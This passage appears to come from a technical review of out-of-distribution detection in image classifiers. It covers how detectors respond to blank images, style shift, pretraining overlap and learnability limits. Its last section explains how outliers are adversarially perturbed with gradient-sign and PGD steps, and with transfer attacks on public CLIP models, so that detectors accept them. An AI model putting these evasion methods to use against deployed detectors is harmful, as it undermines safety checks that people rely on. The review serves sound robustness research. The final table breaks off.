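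| Network | Detector | Black | White | Gray | Random plain color | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| ViT, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, pretrained | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

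On the pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and gray image, while MSP, a much simpler score, rejected them all. Such failures could easily matter in practice, because a broken or covered camera may produce a blank image. The Mahalanobis detector did reject 97% of images filled with a single random color, so a developer who tested only those would have missed this problem.

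Detectors that do well on natural photographs often fail here. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Two scores based on cosine similarity each failed several tests on only seven networks. This fits Müller and Hein's explanation that blank images get past detectors because their feature vectors are short, a problem that Mahalanobis++ solves.

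A developer could also catch blank images with a few lines of code, without any detector. That wouldn't help with the gramophones, which are ordinary photographs. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 88% of them on the pretrained ConvNeXt, while MSP rejected every one. A system could run both detectors and flag an image if either one rejects it, but this would cause more false alarms. If each rejects 5% of ID images, the two together reject up to 10%. Running both would catch the gramophones and the blank images, but almost none of the fur seals.

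## Do detectors respond to new categories or to other differences?

A detector can separate outliers from known images without responding to their new categories. Outlier images usually come from a different source, so they may also differ from ImageNet photographs in resolution, framing, style or background. A detector that picked up only these other differences would still get a high AUROC on such a test, but it would miss a new category, such as a fur seal, in an ordinary ImageNet photograph. Researchers try to change one thing at a time to find out what a detector responds to.

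### Separating the two kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. They used ImageNet-OOD for new classes with little change of source. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-R, which has paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 known classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches of all 1,000. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the scores. In the first two columns, the renditions and sketches count as in-distribution (ID), so a detector that responds only to category should score well above 50%.

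| Score | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet photographs against OpenImage-O | ImageNet photographs against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.0% | 46.4% | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| MaxLogit | 40.4% | 41.0% | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 38.9% | 39.9% | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ASH | 46.2% | 41.8% | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ViM | 35.9% | 31.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.8% | 30.7% | 76.0% | 64.8% |

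All the figures in the first two columns are below 50%, so a sketch of a known object usually scores lower than a photograph of an unknown one. This happens with MSP too, but more often with the newer scores.

The last two columns show how much the newer scores gain over MSP. On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another collection, ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points and ASH beats it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's lead disappears and ASH falls slightly behind MSP. The best of the nine scores there, which is based on cosine similarity, beats MSP by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the scores disagreed most and found that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, while ASH tends to flag images that look like text.

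The two outlier sets also contain different classes, so the gains may have shrunk partly because ImageNet-OOD's categories are harder. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues controlled for similarity. They used a separate self-supervised network to measure how far each image lies from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, then compared renditions of known classes with photographs of new classes at the same distance. At middle distances, their fitted lines give the energy score an AUROC of about 87% for telling renditions from ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only about 80% for new classes. For MSP, both figures are about 80%.

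Enlarging an image can change its score even when its category and the classifier's prediction stay the same. In a single example from Yang and colleagues, an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich scored above at least 99% of ImageNet-OOD images with all four detectors they tried. After they enlarged it, the classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence. The photograph still scored above 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images with MSP, but above only 62% with ViM.

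Yang and colleagues also computed scores on networks with random, untrained weights. The detectors flagged blurred photographs and accepted noisy ones, but performed near chance on ImageNet-OOD. They argue that nothing should count as ID for a network that has learned nothing. That is debatable for the Mahalanobis distance, which still takes its class means from ImageNet images. But the result shows that a score can respond to blur even when the network has learned no categories, and that ImageNet-OOD contains few such low-level cues.

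Wang, Vaze and Han reached a similar conclusion in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, using a ResNet-50 and a different test. They counted renditions as images the detector should flag, so sensitivity to style helped it. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised the AUROC on ImageNet-R from 80.5% to 86.7%, but made almost no difference on SSB-hard (75.0% and 75.1%). Contamination in SSB-hard could hide part of a six-point gain, but probably not all of it.

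MaxLogit did not react more strongly than MSP to every kind of covariate shift. In another test from the same paper, where the shifted images showed known birds pasted onto new backgrounds, the two were within 0.3 points of each other.

Wang, Vaze and Han also found that outlier exposure works best when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. On CIFAR-10, it raised MSP's average AUROC on six outlier sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. On ImageNet, using training outliers from Places raised the AUROC on SSB-hard by half a point, while using a large general photo collection lowered it by 2.5 points.

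### Do these findings hold for newer models?

Both studies date from before 2025, and their ImageNet experiments used convolutional networks without larger pretraining. One of the findings does not hold for all newer networks. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues report that MaxLogit is slightly worse than MSP with their ResNet-50 but clearly better with the largest DINOv2 network, where its FPR@95 is 44.8%, compared with 56.2% for MSP. So the choice of score can matter for new categories too, at least when the features are good enough.

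*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) also concludes that the features matter more than the score. It compares a small convolutional network trained from scratch with a fine-tuned Vision Transformer, using the CIFAR sets and TinyImageNet. On both networks, scores based on class probabilities were best at finding the classifier's mistakes. For distant outliers, scores based on distances or class boundaries did better on the convolutional network, while GradNorm and a reconstruction-based score did well on the transformer.

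These rankings may not apply to larger datasets. GradNorm was the worst of 18 detectors that Shin and Kim tested with a ViT on NINCO. The study also doesn't separate the two kinds of shift. It groups outlier sets by their distance from the known images in CLIP's feature space, and that distance can reflect style as well as category.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports results on a standard test with ImageNet-1K as the known classes and on a *full-spectrum* test, which keeps the same outliers but adds renditions, corrupted photographs and newly collected images of known classes to the ID data. The table gives AUROCs with a DINOv2 backbone.

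| Detector | SSB-hard, standard | SSB-hard, full-spectrum | NINCO, standard | NINCO, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 63.6% | 48.0% | 75.8% | 59.5% |
| MaxLogit | 64.5% | 49.1% | 77.1% | 61.2% |
| OODD | 76.2% | 54.9% | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| OCO | 72.1% | 58.3% | 81.3% | 67.5% |

All ten detectors in the comparison lost 14 to 28 points on SSB-hard, and eight ended below 50%. Large-scale pretraining has therefore not removed the sensitivity to style that Yang and colleagues found.

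OCO is Dai and colleagues' own method. They blame *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to rely on a few easily learned cues and ignore the rest of the scene. OCO divides an image's features into six parts, predicts a class for each part, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images. For example, "dog" and "cat" together would be normal, but "penguin" and "camel" would be suspicious. OCO has the best full-spectrum results in the table, but it still loses about 14 points on both outlier sets, compared with 15 or 16 for MaxLogit. It already had most of its advantage in the standard test, so it does little to reduce the sensitivity to style.

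Backgrounds can also cause the opposite error, by making an outlier look familiar. If most training photographs of dogs show grass, a detector may mistake a cat on grass for a dog. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tests this on several datasets in which the class and the background are strongly linked. In one, the known classes are city cars and country cars, and the outliers are the usual surroundings without a car. MSP had an AUROC of 38.5%, which means it usually gave higher confidence to a scene without a car than to one with a car. The Mahalanobis distance reached 91.8% on the same features, but on a set of animals in varied surroundings it reached only 62.9%, compared with 79.7% for MSP.

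### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to post-hoc detection based on uncertainty as well as on unusual features. MSP measures how sure the classifier is about which known label to choose, but like feature distance, it doesn't directly show whether the object belongs to a known class.

A small made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a network tells cars from trucks using two features. Cars cluster around (2, 0) and trucks around (−2, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. Only the first feature, x₁, separates the two classes, so the logits are x₁ for "car" and −x₁ for "truck". The highest class probability is then

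$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2|x_1|}}$$

| Image | Features | MSP | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | (2, 0) | 0.982 | 0 | Accept |
| Car at night | (2, 6) | 0.982 | 36 | Accept |
| Dog | (3, 6) | 0.998 | 37 | Flag |
| Bus | (2, 0) | 0.982 | 0 | Flag |

MSP gives the dog the highest score because the dog lies farthest from the boundary between cars and trucks. MaxLogit and energy fail in the same way. The Mahalanobis distance flags the dog but gives it nearly the same score as a car at night. The bus has exactly the same features as a typical car, so no score computed from these features can flag it.

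Real networks fail in similar ways. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 and found that it was about as confident on dogs as on trucks. The bus example corresponds to their experiment with cats and dogs, in which the network had learned no feature that separates the two.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label to give them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of scores based on the classifier's outputs fell to about 60%.

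They also tested several common remedies. One is to measure *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty about the model's parameters, for example by checking how much separately trained networks disagree. But this uncertainty shrinks as ID training data grows, even though outliers remain just as common. In a small experiment with three known classes, more training data made detection worse.

Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble flagging hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

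Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. For each network and each kind of outlier, researchers have to measure how closely uncertainty and unusual features correlate with new categories.

### When can OOD detection be learned?

The best possible score would be the ratio between how likely an image is among ID images and how likely it is among outliers:

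$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}$$

Training data from the known classes provide information only about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector that has learned the ID distribution perfectly and uses its density as the score gets an AUROC of

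$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \left(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\right)^2 \approx 85.5\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A much cruder rule, which gives smaller numbers higher scores, gets Φ(√2), or about 92.1%. But if the outliers had a mean of −2 instead, the crude rule would get only 7.9%, while the density would still get 85.5%. The ID data are identical in the two cases, so they can't show which rule to use.

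Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework to study when this problem can be overcome. In this framework, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, will very probably come close to the best achievable result in every case the theory covers. They derive a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. They also point out that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

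Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the amount needed can vary by case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. They provide algorithms for the learnable cases and work out how much data the algorithms need.

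These results suggest that a guarantee requires some assumption about the possible outliers. In the example with single numbers, knowing that outliers tend to be larger than ID inputs would be enough. Negative labels play a similar role for a vision-language model. The results don't predict the error rate of any particular detector on NINCO.

### Should detectors look for new classes or for errors?

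Some researchers would not count a reaction to covariate shift as a mistake. Wang, Vaze and Han imagine a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognize cars in daylight. In their example, a detector should flag bicycles, but also images taken at night, because the system may be worse at recognizing cars in the dark.

The objection is that a good classifier should cope with such changes. Li and colleagues note that developers design networks to give the same answer when an image's appearance changes, which conflicts with using the same outputs to detect the change. Training for detection can also make the classifier less robust. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%.

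Failure detection offers a compromise in which the detector should flag an image only if the classifier gets it wrong. Its supporters argue that these errors are what matter for safety. The detector should not flag a correctly recognized car at night, but it should flag every image from a new class, because none of the classifier's labels is right.

By this standard, MSP beat the other eight scores in all five of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for MaxLogit, although MaxLogit was slightly ahead at detecting new classes. To explain the reversal, Yang and colleagues split the ID images into those that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong:

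| Comparison | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified images against outliers | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Misclassified images against outliers | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly classified images against misclassified ones | 86.4% | 77.7% |

MaxLogit's advantage in new-class detection comes entirely from giving higher scores to misclassified images. That is the wrong behavior if the goal is to catch errors.

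The results also weaken the case for treating sensitivity to covariate shift as a safety feature. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified renditions it also rejected. MSP rejected 42% of them, energy 61% and ViM 69%. These rejections were false alarms whether the goal was to detect classification failures or new classes.

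Failure detection makes it harder to compare detectors across networks, because whether an image counts as an outlier depends on the classifier. It also doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar object from a misclassified familiar one, although the two may call for different responses. A developer might add a class for fur seals, but would improve the existing classifier if it misclassified sea lions.

The common tests measure different goals:

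| Test | Images to accept | Images to flag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against SSB-hard, ImageNet-OOD or Fi-ImageNet-1k | Known classes | New classes from ImageNet's own collections | New-class detection with little change of source |
| ImageNet-1K against NINCO, OpenImage-O, Textures or iNaturalist plants | Known classes | New classes, mostly from other sources | New-class detection mixed with covariate shift |
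| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Known classes | New classes at the same resolution | New-class detection |
| ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-R | Ordinary photographs | Renditions of known classes | Detection of covariate shift |
| Full-spectrum tests | Known classes in any style | New classes | New-class detection despite covariate shift |
| Failure-detection tests | Correctly classified images | Misclassified images and new classes | Detection of the classifier's errors |

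A detector should flag a fur seal under every goal except detecting covariate shift. The goals differ on a pencil sketch of a sea lion. In a full-spectrum test, the detector must accept the sketch even if the classifier mislabels it. Such errors are common. In Dai and colleagues' experiment with 200 ImageNet classes, the standard classifier labeled only 45% of the renditions correctly.

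## Does it matter whether the model saw the outliers in pretraining?

An outlier belongs to none of the classifier's classes, but its category may have been in the pretraining data. A collection of web images large enough to train CLIP or DINOv3 probably includes fur seals, tayras and most other things a test could use as outliers. A high score may therefore show that a model can recognize these things, not that it would detect something new.

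The overlap is easiest to trace for labeled data. The outliers in SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, and five of the eight ImageNet classifiers compared earlier were trained on its labels. Nearly all of NINCO's images come from elsewhere, but 55 of its 64 categories are also in ImageNet-21K, according to *In or Out?*. Many CIFAR-100 classes are in ImageNet-21K too, which may partly explain why pretrained models do so well when those classes are the outliers.

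Overlap between the pretraining data and the outliers could also make detection harder. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) warns that CLIP may rely on features it has already learned and assign an outlier to an in-distribution class.

### Pretraining with and without labels

In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this with networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some by self-supervision. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100. The familiar outliers were ImageNet validation photographs of objects such as toasters and hourglasses. The networks had trained on other photographs from the same classes, but not on these. The table gives AUROCs for MSP.

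| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Against CIFAR-10 | Against familiar outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |

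DINO classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the supervised ViT-S, but it was 33 points worse at detecting the familiar outliers. Other scores based on the probe's outputs didn't fix this. With MoCo v2, the energy score reached only 34.9%, meaning it usually scored a familiar outlier as more in-distribution than a real CIFAR-100 image. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods, also finds that accuracy doesn't reliably predict OOD detection performance.

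Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the features of each class are arranged. Training with labels pushes all toasters toward nearly the same features, so they form a compact cluster that tends to stay outside the regions the probe assigns to CIFAR-100 classes. Self-supervised training leaves toasters' features more scattered, and some fall where the probe is confident of a known class. This explanation is plausible, but the paper illustrates it with a drawing and doesn't measure how compact the clusters are.

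Their remedy is to ignore the probe and measure distances in the original feature space. The score is

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

where $\hat\phi_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest normalized feature vector among the ID training images. With DINO, this raised the AUROC on the familiar outliers from 56.6% to 100%.

### Familiar outliers or sharper images?

A perfect score is suspicious because the enlarged CIFAR images look blurry and the ImageNet photographs are sharp, so a distance score could separate them by sharpness alone. When CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes and CIFAR-100 the outliers, both sets were blurry, and the nearest-neighbor score reached only 77–84% on the four ResNet-50 networks. MSP did better on all four, at 85–88%.

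The difference in sharpness could also partly explain why DINO did poorly with MSP. Two further experiments by Miyai and colleagues help separate the explanations.

In one test, CIFAR-10 remained the set of known classes, but the outliers were sharp photographs of plants and scenes from outside ImageNet-1K's classes. SwAV had trailed the supervised ResNet-50 by 14.7 points on familiar outliers, but it trailed by at most 1.2 points on these. This suggests that familiarity matters for SwAV. MoCo v2 still trailed by 11 to 14 points, about half its gap on familiar outliers, so familiarity can't explain the whole gap.

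When the known classes came from Food-101 or Caltech-101, whose images are ordinary photographs, DINO trailed the supervised ViT-S by only four or five points on familiar outliers. The 33-point gap on CIFAR-100 is therefore a poor guide to how much labels matter with ordinary photographs. However, MoCo v2 still trailed by 25 points on Food-101.

Fine-tuning the whole network also removed most of the difference. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the supervised ViT-S reached 99.4% on familiar outliers and DINO reached 99.1%, up from 98.2% and 80.0% with the networks frozen. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned about the outliers, but don't test that explanation.

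Pretraining with labels isn't always better, either. Miyai and colleagues found that a CLIP ViT-B/16 with a linear probe was much worse than a supervised one at rejecting familiar outliers. But *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which compares 25 networks, reports that the features of a much larger CLIP model beat those from supervised ImageNet pretraining on ImageNet-based tests.

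### Familiar and unfamiliar classes in NINCO

NINCO allows a more direct test for ImageNet-21K. If pretraining helps mainly by teaching a network the outlier classes, it should help more on the 55 categories that ImageNet-21K includes than on the nine it doesn't. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two groups in the effect of pretraining. The table gives the average FPR@95 for five architectures they tested both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, using the best detector in each case.

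| Architecture | Nine unfamiliar classes, ImageNet-1K only | Nine unfamiliar classes, with ImageNet-21K | 55 familiar classes, ImageNet-1K only | 55 familiar classes, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 56.2% | 31.7% | 57.2% | 26.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 56.9% | 34.3% | 60.6% | 35.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.2% | 27.5% | 58.7% | 37.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 49.2% | 43.0% | 58.1% | 47.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 51.4% | 33.8% | 54.6% | 47.3% |

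On average, pretraining lowered the error by 20 points on the unfamiliar classes and 19 on the familiar ones. This is good evidence that pretraining also helps with categories that weren't in its labels.

The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of familiarity, because nine classes are very few. The error on each class can range from 0% to 100%, so one class can shift the group's average by up to 11 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues also caution that the two groups differ in difficulty. The result depends on the detector, too. With MSP, pretraining lowered the error more on the familiar classes (by 16 points, versus 9 on the unfamiliar ones). With the Mahalanobis distance, it lowered the error more on the unfamiliar classes (by 18 points, versus 11 on the familiar ones).

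*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also finds that an intermediate stage of training on ImageNet-12K helps CLIP detect outliers. In the NINCO results, this stage lowered the best error of two CLIP encoders by 9 and 14 points on outlier classes that were in the labeled data, and by about 14 points each on classes that weren't. Learning the outliers' own labels might contribute to the improvement, but it can't account for the gains on the second group.

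### Why EVA02-L and DINOv3 don't settle the question

EVA02-L's 18-point lead over the DINOv3-7B probe on SSB-hard may not come from its training on ImageNet-21K labels. Only EVA02-L was fully fine-tuned, and the ViT-S experiments show that full fine-tuning can make a large difference. The two models also differ in architecture, size and training images.

Other results from Rozumnyi and colleagues show that training on the outlier labels isn't enough to match EVA02-L. ViT-B/16, SwinV2-B and ConvNeXt-B were all trained on ImageNet-21K labels and then fully fine-tuned, yet their errors on SSB-hard are 14 to 17 points higher than EVA02-L's and much closer to DINOv3's. But these networks are far smaller than DINOv3, so training on the labels may have compensated for their size.

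EVA02-L's lead shrinks to about one point on NINCO. ImageNet-21K includes most of NINCO's categories, so EVA02-L should lead clearly there too if knowing the categories were its main advantage. The lead may shrink because NINCO shares very few images with ImageNet-21K. SSB-hard takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so EVA02-L may have trained on some of the SSB-hard test photographs, with their correct labels.

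A cleaner experiment would compare EVA02-L trained with and without SSB-hard's classes in ImageNet-21K. Removing an equal number of images of other classes from the version that includes SSB-hard's classes would keep the amount of data the same.

### Training on a few examples of each outlier

Developers sometimes know which outliers to expect and can collect examples. Fort and colleagues tested how many they would need, using the transformer from their CIFAR experiments. They trained a linear classifier on its features with 110 classes, the 100 known ones from CIFAR-100 and the ten outlier classes from CIFAR-10. The detector score is the total probability of the known classes:

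$$s(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{100} p_c(x)$$

With one image per outlier class, the classifier had only ten outliers to learn from, compared with 50,000 known images. The training procedure repeated each outlier 500 times so that every class had equal weight. The table gives the AUROC on new images from the same classes.

| Images per outlier class | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
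| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

The same network had reached 96.2% without any outlier examples, so one image of each outlier class closed about two-thirds of the gap to 100%. If one image of a horse is enough to find most of the others, the features must already group these outliers well. Fine-tuning helps most when examples are scarce. It also makes the outlier labels less important, so a developer can put all the examples into one "outlier" class with little loss.

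This is useful for outliers that recur. Fort and colleagues suggest adding each newly discovered outlier to the training data, so the system recognizes similar ones later. But the first one has to be detected by another method. Their test outliers came from the same ten classes as the examples, so the 98.7% doesn't measure how well the system detects an eleventh class that nobody had thought to include. In Lee and Kang's experiment, the AUROC fell by about 20 points when the outliers came from a different dataset. That result is a better guide to this case, although their networks had no large-scale pretraining.

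### Tests with unfamiliar outliers

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* recommends testing on specialized images that are less likely to be in CLIP's pretraining data, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. For a near-OOD test, the known and unknown classes would have to come from the same field, because a tissue sample is easy to tell from ImageNet's dogs and airliners, but an unknown tissue type may be hard to tell from known ones. Public medical and satellite datasets may end up in web-scale training data, so even these tests would need checking for overlap.

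Another option is to test on outliers discovered after the pretraining data was collected. The genomics benchmark in Fort and colleagues' study comes close, because its test outliers are bacteria discovered after 2016. The transformer's pretraining used unlabeled DNA from the known classes and from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, but none from the test outliers.

The transformer still reached an AUROC of 77%, 11 points above the best earlier result, which suggests that pretraining can help with classes missing from the pretraining data. But the researchers used the 2011–2016 bacteria as practice outliers when choosing which version of the network to test, which gave the detector some indirect help. Giving the detector examples of the test outliers raised the AUROC to about 88%, still well below the CIFAR results.

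Fort and colleagues also measured the genetic distance from each test class to its nearest known class. With an older convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC had no visible relationship to this distance. With the pretrained transformer, detection was better overall and tended to improve with distance, so the new bacteria most like the known ones were generally the hardest to detect.

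## What happens when an outlier is adversarially perturbed?

The outliers so far had not been altered to fool a detector. An attacker can slightly change the pixels of an outlier that a detector rejects until the detector accepts it. A change that a person would hardly notice is often enough to fool even the best detectors on the CIFAR pair.

### How a small change moves the score

A detector score is a function of the image's pixels, and for most detectors one can compute its gradient. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, how fast the score rises or falls as that value changes. Developers train networks with the same kind of calculation, except that they adjust the weights and an attacker adjusts the image. For a small change δ,

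$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the budget. The best choice is to raise every value whose gradient is positive by ε and lower every other value by ε. The score then rises by εnw, where n is the number of pixel values and w is the average absolute gradient. A color image of 384 × 384 pixels has 442,368 values. With a budget of 1/255, which is one step on the 256-level scale that most image files use, the rise is

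$$\frac{442{,}368}{255}\,w \approx 1{,}735\,w$$

Random noise of the same size does much less, because about half of its changes push the score the wrong way. If every gradient has size w and the noise has random signs, the typical change in the score is only

$$\frac{\sqrt{442{,}368}}{255}\,w \approx 2.6\,w$$

If w is 0.001, the chosen perturbation raises an outlier's score by about 1.7, so the detector accepts an outlier that originally scored 1 unit below the threshold. Random noise would typically move the score by less than 0.003.

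Real networks aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the image does. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x_t)\big)$$

The *fast gradient sign method* takes a single step of this kind. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the step and trims any change that exceeds the budget.

### Attacks on the CIFAR detectors

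Fort, who also led the 2021 CIFAR experiments, tested adversarially perturbed outliers in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. The main target was a ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort enlarged 128 CIFAR-10 images to 384 pixels and ran 30 gradient-sign steps on each to make it look more in-distribution. The attack reduced one airplane image's Mahalanobis distance from about 2,800, which is typical for an outlier, to about 600, well inside the range of real CIFAR-100 images.

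The table compares the perturbed outliers with unaltered CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 1/255.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR@95 after, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% | 56% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% | 24% |
| CLIP with outlier names | 94.7% | under 10% | 89% |

An AUROC of 27.5% means a perturbed outlier scores above a random CIFAR-100 image about 72% of the time. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the detector would then accept ordinary outliers and reject most known images.

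Fort doesn't report FPR@95, but the AUROC sets a lower limit on it. If the detector accepts a share f of the outliers, it rejects 1 − f of them, and all of these score below the 95% of ID images that it accepts. The AUROC must therefore be at least 0.95(1 − f), which gives

$$f \ge 1 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{0.95}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula. The true error rates could be much higher.

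Detection was no more robust for far outliers. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 99.4% to 34.5%, lower than on CIFAR-10. The AUROC of the relative version fell from 97.2% to 43.2%, so it lost most of its advantage.

The experiment used only 128 images, but the standard error of each AUROC is at most about 4.4 points, which is too small to explain these results. A bigger limitation is that Fort used one simple attack. Each step changed a pixel value by 0.0003, so a perturbation needed at least 13 steps to reach 1/255, and Fort estimated the score at that point by interpolating between steps. An attack designed for that budget might well be more effective.

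*RODEO* (2025) reports that a heavier attack, PGD, reduced the AUROCs of a Vision Transformer with MSP from 99.5% and 95.1% on the two CIFAR tests to 0.0% on both. The relative Mahalanobis distance's 71.8% is therefore better read as its result against a fairly weak attack than as a guaranteed level of robustness.

### Ensembles and image size

Fort found that averaging the scores of two networks reduced the damage, as did letting the attacker alter only the original 32-pixel image, before enlargement. The figures below are AUROCs after an attack at 1/255. Without an attack, these detectors all score between 96.9% and 98.0%.

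| Network | Image the attacker changes | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 384 pixels | 41.3% | 71.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 224 pixels | 56.1% | 69.8% |
| ViT-L/32 with ResNet front end | 224 pixels | 54.9% | 68.5% |
| Average of the two 224-pixel networks | 224 pixels | 68.7% | 78.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 32 pixels, then enlarged | 93.1% | 90.1% |

The attack on the ensemble used the gradient of the averaged score, so the attacker knew about both networks. Averaging still helped by 9 to 14 points, likely because the two networks' gradients often point in different directions. If raising a pixel value raises one score and lowers the other, the effects partly cancel, and the attacker gains little from changing that pixel.

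Image size made a much larger difference. A 32-pixel image has 3,072 values, and enlarging it to 384 pixels spreads each one over about 144 values. An attacker who perturbs the 32-pixel image cannot adjust those 144 separately, so the effects cancel again wherever their gradients have different signs. Enlarged CIFAR images are also smooth, whereas an attack at 384 pixels can add fine patterns that they would not contain.

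The relevant result depends on where the attacker can intervene. If a system accepts only 32-pixel files, the last row applies better, and this attack does fairly little harm. But that row is based on only 32 images, too few to show which of the two scores is more robust. Systems that accept full-size photographs give an attacker far more pixel values to change, and most practical uses of the ImageNet detectors would involve such systems.

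### Attacks without access to the target

Fort's attacks require the target network's weights. When developers build on public models, an attacker may be able to get those weights or attack without them. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) points out that a few organizations publish most of the popular pretrained models and that many developers use them without fine-tuning. An attacker can guess which model a system uses and download it. The same concern applies to newer detectors that use frozen DINOv3 features.

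They tested two attacks. The first makes an outlier look like a chosen known class c. In CLIP's feature space, it maximizes

$$\cos(x+\delta,\,c) - 0.25\,\cos(x+\delta,\,x)$$

The first term moves the image toward the class name, and the second moves it away from where it started. The attacker needs only one class name and no training images. Inkawhich and colleagues computed these images over 500 steps with two public CLIP models. They then tested the images on one of those models and on a third CLIP model that the attack had not used, with MCM as the detector.

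| Known classes | AUROC, model used in the attack | AUROC, other model | FPR@95, other model |
|---|---|---|---|
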